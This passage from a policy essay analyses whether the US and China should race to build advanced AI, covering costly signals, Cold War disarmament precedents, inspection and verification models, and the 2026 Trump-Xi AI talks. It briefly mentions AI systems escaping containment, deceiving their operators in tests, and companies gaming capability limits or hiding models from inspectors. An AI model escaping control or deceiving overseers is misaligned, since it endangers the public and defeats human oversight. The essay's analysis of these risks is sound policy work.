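The leader can also slow down at less risk. If the United States is seven months ahead, it can spend three months on extra testing and still be four months ahead, while China would fall ten months behind by doing the same. If the leader would probably win at a careful pace, racing adds little to its chance of victory, which is the case shown in the bottom row of the earlier table. With a gain of 5 points and an added risk of 10, a Chinese victory would have to be 67% worse to justify American racing.

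So the lead does break the symmetry, but it counts against the United States, which has the lead and therefore needs a stronger reason to race than China would. That doesn't justify China in racing, because a country that cuts corners to catch up also endangers everyone else.

An advocate may object that a lead of a few months is too small to give away, especially now that AI systems help build their successors. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research led by its own model, Claude, has grown from under 1% to 26%. If progress speeds up, a three-month pause gives up more progress than it used to. But the country with the better AI gets more of this help, so its lead may grow without cutting corners. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the leader's work its rival can copy or steal during the pause.

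### Does anyone spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner answers that the leader should race so that it can slow down later. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra work on control while AI is improving fastest. Racing may then be sensible in the same way as working overtime to pay for an operation, even though the overtime is bad for one's health.

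A leader's best argument for racing is that it will use its lead to make its system safer, and this can succeed only if the leader eventually does so. There is at least one good precedent, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and didn't release it until March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. But companies have since cut the time they allow for testing, as Brundage observed.

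Ordinary safety measures cost so little that it is hard to justify a country with a large lead skipping them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, estimates that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion would have made companies publish their safety plans, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they found. The essay estimates that this would cost about 1% as much as training a model, and allows another 1% for stricter laws later. With both costs included, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

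Selling chips to China shrinks the American lead far more than safety laws would. The same essay cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. If the US government allowed sales of a leading chip, the United States would add only about twice as much as China. The government has since allowed some sales of powerful chips. People who oppose safety laws because of China but support chip sales are accepting a much larger loss of the lead for money than the one they reject for safety.

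Some safety measures would even protect the lead. Astral Codex Ten points out that a data center built to keep a hostile AI from getting out is also harder for spies to get into. But its estimate covers testing and paperwork, not a long pause, and a year's pause would more than use up a seven-month lead.

Aschenbrenner illustrates his plan with a country that is two years ahead and pauses for six months. If the real lead is about seven months, an advocate of the plan can always say that it is still too short to allow a pause. The plan would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance how long the lead would have to be, who would order the pause and how long it would last.

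Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner expects the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. If either step fails, the lead provides much less safety than he hopes.

### What is winning for?

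The lead will probably not last forever, so the winner needs a plan for when the loser catches up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing to imagine that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders see that it works, declare an emergency and build their own. Gwern asks what the United States would do in the meantime.

Gwern lists some things the country that builds AGI first could do with it. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or get the United Nations to ban rival systems and then bomb the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology to buy China off, or just enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. The violent options could start the war that racing was supposed to make unnecessary. Sharing is peaceful, but a government willing to share afterwards could have offered to do so before taking the risk. Settling for the growth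 would mean the country took all the risks of racing for a year's head start. Gwern also rejects asking the AGI for a better plan, because a government unwilling to carry out any of the workable plans won't become willing just because the AGI recommends one.

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow while only the United States had the bomb, which might have preserved the monopoly but was never going to happen.

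An advocate can answer that a year's lead in superintelligence would be worth far more than four years' lead in atomic bombs, because the winner could improve its AI so quickly that the loser never caught up. That would be a reason to win, but the advocate still has to say what the winner would do to a nuclear-armed rival that could foresee this. The winner could instead use its year to demand a safety agreement, as Aschenbrenner suggests. This is probably the best use of a lead, although a rival that expects the demand has a reason to act before the leader is strong enough to make it.

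If AI is less powerful than that, there may be nothing to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. A country that came second with an ordinary technology would lose some sales, and avoiding that loss would hardly justify a 10% risk of disaster.

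To win, a racer must also be able to control what it has built. The AI researcher Katja Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the race to one between cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers. If soldiers are likely enough, a city gains nothing by being first, however wicked its rival is.

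Suppose racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control, whoever finishes first. If that risk starts at 10%, the country's chance of finishing first and keeping control rises from 45% to 59.5%. Counting a loss of control as worth nothing, racing is then worthwhile if the rival's victory would be more than about 26% worse than the country's own. If the risk starts at 80%, the chance of finishing first and keeping control rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and the rival's victory would have to be about 91% worse. At that level of risk, hardly any difference between two governments could justify either one racing.

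## Can one side's restraint reassure the other?

Even if neither the United States nor China has a justification for racing that the other lacks, either government might still break the symmetry by holding back first. If each races mainly because it fears that the other will, one side's restraint might reassure its rival. A promise to hold back isn't enough, because a government planning to race in secret would make the same promise.

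### What makes a signal believable

A used-car dealer who offers a warranty gives buyers a reason to trust him, because the warranty costs him little if his cars are sound and a lot if they aren't. Political scientists apply the same idea to states, using the term "costly signal" for an act that a well-meaning state can accept but an aggressive one would avoid.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such signals succeed, and he developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

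Suppose a state could scrap some missiles that are useful mostly for a surprise attack. The missiles are worth 1 unit to a defensive state but 10 to an aggressive one, which has plans for them. If a calmer rival is worth 5 units to either kind of state, only the defensive one will scrap its missiles, so the rival can tell which kind it faces. If the missiles were worth just 3 to the aggressive state, it would scrap them too, and the rival would learn nothing. If they were instead worth 6 to the defensive state, neither kind would scrap them.

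In practice a signal only changes the odds. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is defensive, meaning that it would hold back if the United States did. They expect a defensive China to take a certain step 80% of the time and an aggressive China to take it 20% of the time. Out of 100 possible Chinas, 40 of the 50 defensive ones would take the step, and so would 10 of the 50 aggressive ones. Since 40 of the 50 that take the step are defensive, the officials should become 80% confident that China is defensive if it takes the step. If China could take the step but doesn't, their confidence should fall to 20%.

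Even 80% might not be enough. In the earlier example, where each state faced a 10% risk of losing control, a state had to be about 82% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. A second step with the same odds would raise the officials' confidence to 94%, provided it was independent of the first and not part of the same trick.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong evidence that signals influence people in the direction he predicted. The result may not carry over to governments, which have more to lose than people in a laboratory and more ways to deceive each other.

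### Small steps, announced in advance

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a series of such steps in the early 1960s. One country would announce a small conciliatory step, invite the other to respond in some form, and carry out the step on schedule. It would keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the other side did nothing. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases as an example.

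The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. This limits the damage if the rival treats restraint as a trick or a weakness, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have.

President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, tried something similar in June 1963. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country resumed. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014), Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming a broadcast of it, and Khrushchev matched the step. The two countries signed a treaty banning such tests that August.

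Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The pause lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill give several reasons in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026). The United States was developing new weapons, and Reagan complained that the Soviets had "finished their tests". His officials also remembered that Khrushchev had begun a similar pause in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. In Kydd's terms, these officials thought an aggressive Soviet Union would also have paused its tests.

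Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a rival to respond to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, which is nearly the opposite of Osgood's advice. A small, reversible step is safe to take, but the rival learns little from it, because an aggressive state can take it safely too.

### Proving that a powerful AI won't be used for conquest

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They assume that the United States will build the AI anyway, and they want to keep a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent that.

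They argue that the United States can't earn this kind of trust by spending money. Suppose it gave up $100 billion to prove its good intentions. An aggressive America would pay as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rival passive until it has a decisive strategic advantage. A penalty imposed only if the United States attacks is more promising, but to restrain an aggressive government, it would have to exceed everything that government expected to gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is probably too small a penalty, since a country that dominates the world has little need for other countries' good opinion.

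Intentions can also change. A peaceful president may lose an election, or become less peaceful once nobody can resist. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival will attack if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If war would be 30% as bad for China as American domination, a 31% chance that America would turn aggressive would be enough for China to attack.

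They consider the following measures, of which the last three are much more speculative.

| Measure | How it would work | How credible Patell and Guest find it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials keep explaining their aims and listening to the rival's fears | Weak alone, because talk is cheap, but useful for arranging stronger measures |
| Written rules for AI systems | Developers add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the document that defines how a system should behave | A helpful signal, but no guarantee, because systems don't reliably follow such documents |
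| Limits built into chips | The hardware prevents AI systems from having especially threatening abilities | Possibly years away, and a system good at ordinary research might still help invent weapons |
| Appointments and oversight | Presidents appoint cautious officials, and Congress gets more say over secret weapons, first strikes and covert action | Modest help, though new rules might themselves suggest that new weapons are coming |
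| Escrow | Another country holds American assets and can seize or destroy them if the United States attacks | Among the more promising signals, but the assets might be worth too little, or the United States might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Useful only if they make up much of the arsenal, and if nobody can fool or alter them |
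| Automatic degradation | An American first strike triggers the shutdown of important American systems | Hard to set the right penalty, and a false alarm could be disastrous |

Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips as escrow. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned, so there would be no date after which the United States could attack without forfeiting them.

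Several technical problems remain open. Nobody can yet make an AI system reliably refuse certain requests, and a foreign government would find it very hard to confirm that a system had such limits or that there was no secret system without them. AI systems also help build their successors, so a limit would have to pass from each generation to the next. A limit that nobody could remove might also be dangerous, because people may need to change a system's goals to correct a mistake. Active shields would need sensors and software that neither their owner nor an enemy could deceive.

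Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether the United States can gain a decisive advantage. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 32%, just above the 30% at which China would attack in the earlier example. Measures that lowered the chance of use from 50% to 40% would bring the risk down to about 26%, and China would wait. If China were certain of the first two claims, the same measures would leave the risk at 40%, and China would still attack.

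Assurances like these could also weaken China's own argument for racing, because coming second would be less frightening. But they would not reduce the risk of the United States losing control of what it built.

### The renunciation of germ weapons

Biological weapons give skeptics of one-sided restraint a powerful example. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving them up, and over the next few years the country destroyed its stocks and converted the laboratories to other uses. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then violated the convention for about two decades, with a program that eventually included 40 to 50 facilities.

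One common explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the FBI and the army gave them some reason to think so, by using a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American program was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

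Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his coauthor Raymond Zilinskas thought it might have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it hadn't affected the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet leadership had also approved the expansion at the end of 1971, before signing the convention.

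Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts more weight on people who stood to gain from the program. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His chief ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran germ warfare. Some of Smirnov's colleagues already doubted that the weapons were worth having, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had simply moved the work to companies and universities.

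Nobody could easily prove him wrong. The Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, when its conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and complained that the visit was superficial.

Nixon's step was also a weak signal. His advisers had told him that germ weapons added little to a country with nuclear weapons, so an aggressive president might have given them up too. The United States also lost little by being deceived, because it still had its nuclear weapons and, as Leitenberg found, the Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach the American mainland outside Alaska. Bidgood and Revill credit Nixon's decision with helping to bring about the convention, but the convention was a limited success because the Soviet Union, one of its main authors, was already planning to break it.

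### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He promised to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to respond. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts, took 503 long-range missiles off alert and stopped nuclear testing for a year. The pause in testing helped persuade Congress to stop American tests in 1992.

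Bidgood and Revill point out that Bush did more to prepare the other side for his offer than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev before the announcement, and Bush telephoned him. The two countries had signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July and had cooperated during the Gulf War. Even so, some Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them.

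The Soviet government reciprocated one act of American restraint while still exploiting another, so the two cases don't show that restraint works between friends and fails between enemies. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its germ program. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed. Within three months of the last appeal, he was matching Bush's nuclear cuts.

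Both leaders had their own reasons for the nuclear cuts. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles when the economy was collapsing, and a failed coup in August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it badly wanted, since both had largely finished modernizing their arsenals. Genetic engineering, by contrast, was just beginning in 1971, and the Soviet military expected it to make germ weapons much better. Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided steps are more likely to succeed when weapons development has leveled off.

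Bombers, ships and missile bases are also easier to watch than laboratories, although neither side inspected the other's stored warheads. The two sides never put the cuts into a binding treaty, and Russia didn't adopt every measure Bush had proposed.

### Why AI is closer to the germ weapons case

AI is improving quickly, as biology was in 1971, and many companies and officials would gain from a bigger program. A data center that has stopped training a dangerous system looks much the same from outside as one that hasn't. If the United States announced a pause, a Chinese official in Smirnov's position could say that the work had moved to a secret site, and his critics would struggle to prove him wrong.

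An AI pause would be much easier to reverse than either case of disarmament. A country that destroys its warheads or biological weapons needs time to replace them, but a company that stops training a system keeps its chips, staff and partly trained model, and might start again the same day. A rival would learn what the company was doing that week, but little about what it would do the next. A race to superintelligence might also be over in less than the 19 months Gorbachev waited for an answer.

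The United States could also lose far more by being deceived this time, because its nuclear weapons might not protect it from a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

Some signals would still be better than others. Sharing safety research is a good first step of the kind Osgood described, but even an aggressive government would want its rivals to keep control of their systems, so sharing it is weak evidence about intentions. Canceling a giant data center is more informative, because rivals can check by satellite that nobody is building it, and a country that changed its mind would need many months to catch up. Keeping chips abroad, as Patell and Guest suggest, has similar advantages.

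The country in the lead risks the least by pausing first, but China would learn little about American intentions from a short pause, because an aggressive leader could take the same risk. A pause long enough to be convincing might use up most of the lead. A short pause may therefore be more useful for starting talks than for proving good intentions. Before announcing one, the president should make sure that no American agency is telling Beijing the pause is fake.

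## Can checked agreements remove the reason to race?

During the Cold War, the two sides sometimes swapped captured spies on a bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam. The prisoners set out from opposite ends at the same time, so neither side had to release its prisoners first. A government in an AI race can similarly offer to stop if its rival also stops.

This conditional promise answers the racing argument, whose fourth premise is that the rival is racing or will race. The promise binds a government only if the rival makes that premise false, so the government can keep racing if its rival does. An official who says her country is racing only because China is should therefore accept such an offer or make it herself.

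China can make the same promise, just as it can make the same argument for racing. Acting on that argument leads both governments to race, but if both make the promise and believe each other, they can both stop. If each waits for the other to stop first, neither will, so they need a date on which both will stop and a way for each to see that the other has done so.

### What a refusal shows

Suppose two neighbors keep noisy guard dogs, and each says he keeps his only because the other has one. One offers to give his dog away on Saturday if the other does the same. If the other man refuses, he probably likes having a dog. But if either of them could easily hide a dog in the cellar, the man who refused may just be afraid of being tricked.

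A government might refuse a checked agreement because it wants superintelligence whether or not anyone else is building it, in which case its talk about the rival was an excuse. It might also refuse because it is behind and unwilling to stay in second place, or because it expects the rival to cheat. That last reason is consistent with racing only out of fear.

The more likely inspectors are to catch a cheat in time, the weaker the fear of cheating is as an excuse for racing. In the earlier example, a state faced a 10% risk of disaster if it built superintelligence alone, 55% if both states did and 100% if only its rival did, so it had to be about 82% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. We can add inspectors to this example and assume that both states go back to racing if a cheat is caught in time. A state that keeps its word while its rival cheats then faces a 55%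 risk if the inspectors succeed and 100% if they fail. A state that cheats while its rival keeps its word faces a 55% risk if they succeed and 10% if they fail.

The trust a state needs before it should keep the agreement is then 82% multiplied by the chance that inspectors fail to catch a cheat in time. If they catch half of all cheats, the state needs to be only 41% sure that its rival is honest. If they catch nine in ten, about 8% is enough. Inspectors protect an honest state from a dishonest rival and remove much of the honest state's own temptation to cheat out of fear.

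If a government refuses a proposed agreement with good inspections, that is strong evidence that it wants to race for its own reasons. Refusing an agreement that nobody could check is hardly evidence of this, but a critic can still ask the government what inspections it would accept. A government that wished it could stop would have every reason to pay for research on detecting secret AI projects. If it says checking is impossible but spends nothing on finding out, its claim that it wishes it could stop is harder to believe.

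Accepting an offer doesn't prove good faith either, as the Soviet Union showed when it signed the ban on biological weapons.

### Showing enough but not too much

Inspections can endanger the country that allows them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because the openness that would assure a rival of a state's compliance can also threaten that state's security, according to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

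One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors searched the country for forbidden weapons, and Iraqi officials suspected them of spying for the United States. The officials were partly right, because American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed targets in Iraq, including those services. A government that expects to be spied on and bombed has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has no forbidden weapons, but its refusal looks to outsiders like evidence that it has them.

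Sometimes no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If inspectors must visit 70 sites to be sure that a country is complying, but its rival could plan a successful attack using what they learn from 50, any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also leave the country open to attack.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because a spy who copies an AI system can run it as soon as he has enough chips, while one who steals missile plans still needs years and a factory to build the missile. Inspectors in a data center would also learn where its power comes from and how it is guarded, which would help a government plan sabotage. The leading country probably has more to fear from theft, while the one behind may worry more about attack.

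Physicists faced a similar difficulty with nuclear warheads, whose design is secret. They developed instruments that measure a warhead behind a screen and show the inspector only a green or red light. Inspectors could likewise count AI chips and check how heavily they had been used without reading the systems stored on them. However, both governments would have to trust the instruments, and inspectors could not use them in undeclared buildings.

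### Would a superintelligence project be easy to spot?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They argue that these have worked in the past when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and wasn't part of the ordinary economy, and they expect both to be true of a superintelligence project. A missile silo meets both conditions, because it has no other use and an inspector can look inside without seeing much else. Inspecting for biological weapons is harder, because the same fermentation tank can produce vaccines or anthrax, and it often stands in a drug company's factory. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets.

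Katzke and Futerman also point out that the first such project would take enormous resources, so only states with AI laboratories, data centers and chip factories could attempt it. Inspectors would therefore have few countries to watch.

Their case is strongest if superintelligence comes from a separate government program like the Manhattan Project, and weaker if it comes from companies that already sell AI to the public. In Gan's model, an AI company working at full speed uses half of its computing power to make its systems more capable and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If the company secretly moved some of the customers' share to research, the same chips would be running in the same building. Inspectors would have trouble detecting the change, as they would with the fermentation tank but not with the silo.

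Cheating also gets easier with time. Suppose a forbidden system would take 100,000 of today's best chips to train. If better algorithms halve the computing needed to train it every year, and chips double in speed every two years, then after four years about 1,600 of the best chips then available would be enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report a model to the government. A treaty that banned only larger training runs would not have covered those models.

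Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting chips remains useful. But negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing as algorithms improved, and each lower limit would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

A cheat could also divide the work among several small sites or move it to a third country. But a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting chips there. They could also watch electricity use, interview engineers and protect people who report secret projects. None of these methods has to be very good by itself. If five methods each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83%.

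### How long could a pause last?

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time there would be if a leading country and a follower six months behind both paused work on more capable AI.

Suppose the follower cheats on the first day. At first it makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but as it gets closer there is less left to learn. It therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and resume.

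This time shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. If a follower began to cheat after two years of keeping to the pause, it could do its own research four times as fast as before and would catch up in 5.74 months.

Inspectors then have to work harder. If they have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any month, their chance of finding it within 12 months is 72%, but within six months it is only 47%. To get back to 72% within six months, they would need a 19% chance each month, which means more inspectors and more intrusive inspections.

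In Gan's model, the two countries can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from the pause. With his example figures, the cost passes that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
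| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

In the model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's progress therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, because it makes the two countries more equal.

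Gan compares his results with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited ones. The pause would last 60 months, nearly twice the longest period in the table.

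The figures depend on a scenario rather than measurements of real countries. Gan assumes, for instance, that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Officials who thought the danger was much smaller would see less to gain from a pause and would presumably pay for less monitoring. He also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that time shrank too, the agreement could end sooner.

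More important, Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the danger to security that concerned Coe and Vaynman. If that danger were as great a burden as the monitoring, the total would double, and the two countries in his example couldn't cooperate even on the first day.

A long pause has another difficulty. If both governments expect the agreement to fail in month 19, each has a reason to start cheating in month 18, and each can foresee that the other does too.

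In the model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would last longer. But a freeze would mean giving up computing that hospitals and businesses want, and it wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 they agreed to talk again, but not to pause AI development. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents decided on the new talks when Trump visited China in May.

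By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the US and Chinese governments to slow AI down together. Forlini reports that Trump answered on September 14 that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that Xi also rejected a slowdown. Trump's answer didn't depend on China's conduct, since he didn't say he would slow down if China did. It also relied on a president's judgment, which nobody can inspect.

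Ten days later Xi came to Washington. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define "incident". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

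The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. A treaty with inspectors would need a more exact definition.

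*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Preserving that lead is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a checked pause by both countries, because such a pause would keep the United States ahead while it lasted. China would have more reason to object.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to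 keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

| Measure | Does it depend on the rival's conduct? | Could the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Yes, since neither can hold them alone | Yes, but attending proves little |
| Warnings about incidents | In practice, since neither is likely to go on warning a silent rival | Hardly, because silence could mean that nothing happened or that someone is hiding it |
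| Exchange of testing methods | In practice, since either could stop sharing | Partly: it can try out a method, but can't tell whether the other kept back a better one |
| Humans in military decisions | Not explicitly: Bessent described a shared principle, not a bargain | Hardly, because a change of software leaves no outward sign |

The leaders settled much less than this list might suggest. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent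 on AI race with China* (2026).

In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) concludes from the September summit that neither government intends to slow down, and adds that the rest of the world isn't part of the conversation. She is right about their present plans. But neither president had offered to stop under inspection, so neither had such an offer to refuse. Their statements therefore don't show whether they are racing for the prize or out of fear. They do show that neither is trying very hard to find out the other's motive.

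### What the companies have proposed

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

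The proposal asks for an agreement among companies, not for OpenAI to stop alone, so it depends on what rivals do. This kind of conditional promise answers the racing argument only if Chinese companies are included. If only the American companies agreed, the US government would have the same reason to race as before.

Altman and Brockman also suggested using perplexity to measure the limits, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is when it predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 10 equally likely words, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it is a single number that inspectors could calculate from texts the company had never seen.

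Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became far more powerful.

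Kaplan objected to how limits would be measured, not to limits themselves. A company can publish figures whatever its rivals do, but outsiders can confirm them only if they can test the models themselves. Even with a perfect measure, inspectors could miss a hidden model just as they could miss an undeclared building, since a company could give them its second-best model and keep the best one to itself.

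### Safer without going slower

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think the U.S. and Chinese governments can make AI less dangerous without first agreeing to slow it down. In their view, neither country is prepared to slow down yet, but the two have much else to discuss.

Cold War agreements offer some support. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate in an emergency. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or threatening each other. These agreements didn't remove any missiles, but they made it less likely that an accident would start a war.

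The warning channel could do something similar for AI. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that alarmed Amodei got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the United States was attacking. A quick call from Washington explaining that it was an accident might stop them from retaliating. But an attacker would say the same thing, so the call would help more if the Americans could also hand over records of what the agents had done.

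A telephone line doesn't give anyone more time to test a system, however, and a warning about a superintelligence that had already escaped might come too late to help. Governments might even take more risks because the line makes them feel safer. The talks are a reason to be less afraid of accidental war, but each country is still as exposed to a rival that finishes first.

Sharing methods of testing AI may be the most valuable part, because a government that sees little danger wouldn't keep an agreement to stop. If Chinese officials ran American tests on Chinese systems, or the other way round, and saw those systems deceive their operators, they might want a limit for their own sake. Both sides would also have a set of tests they understood, which inspectors would need to enforce a limit.
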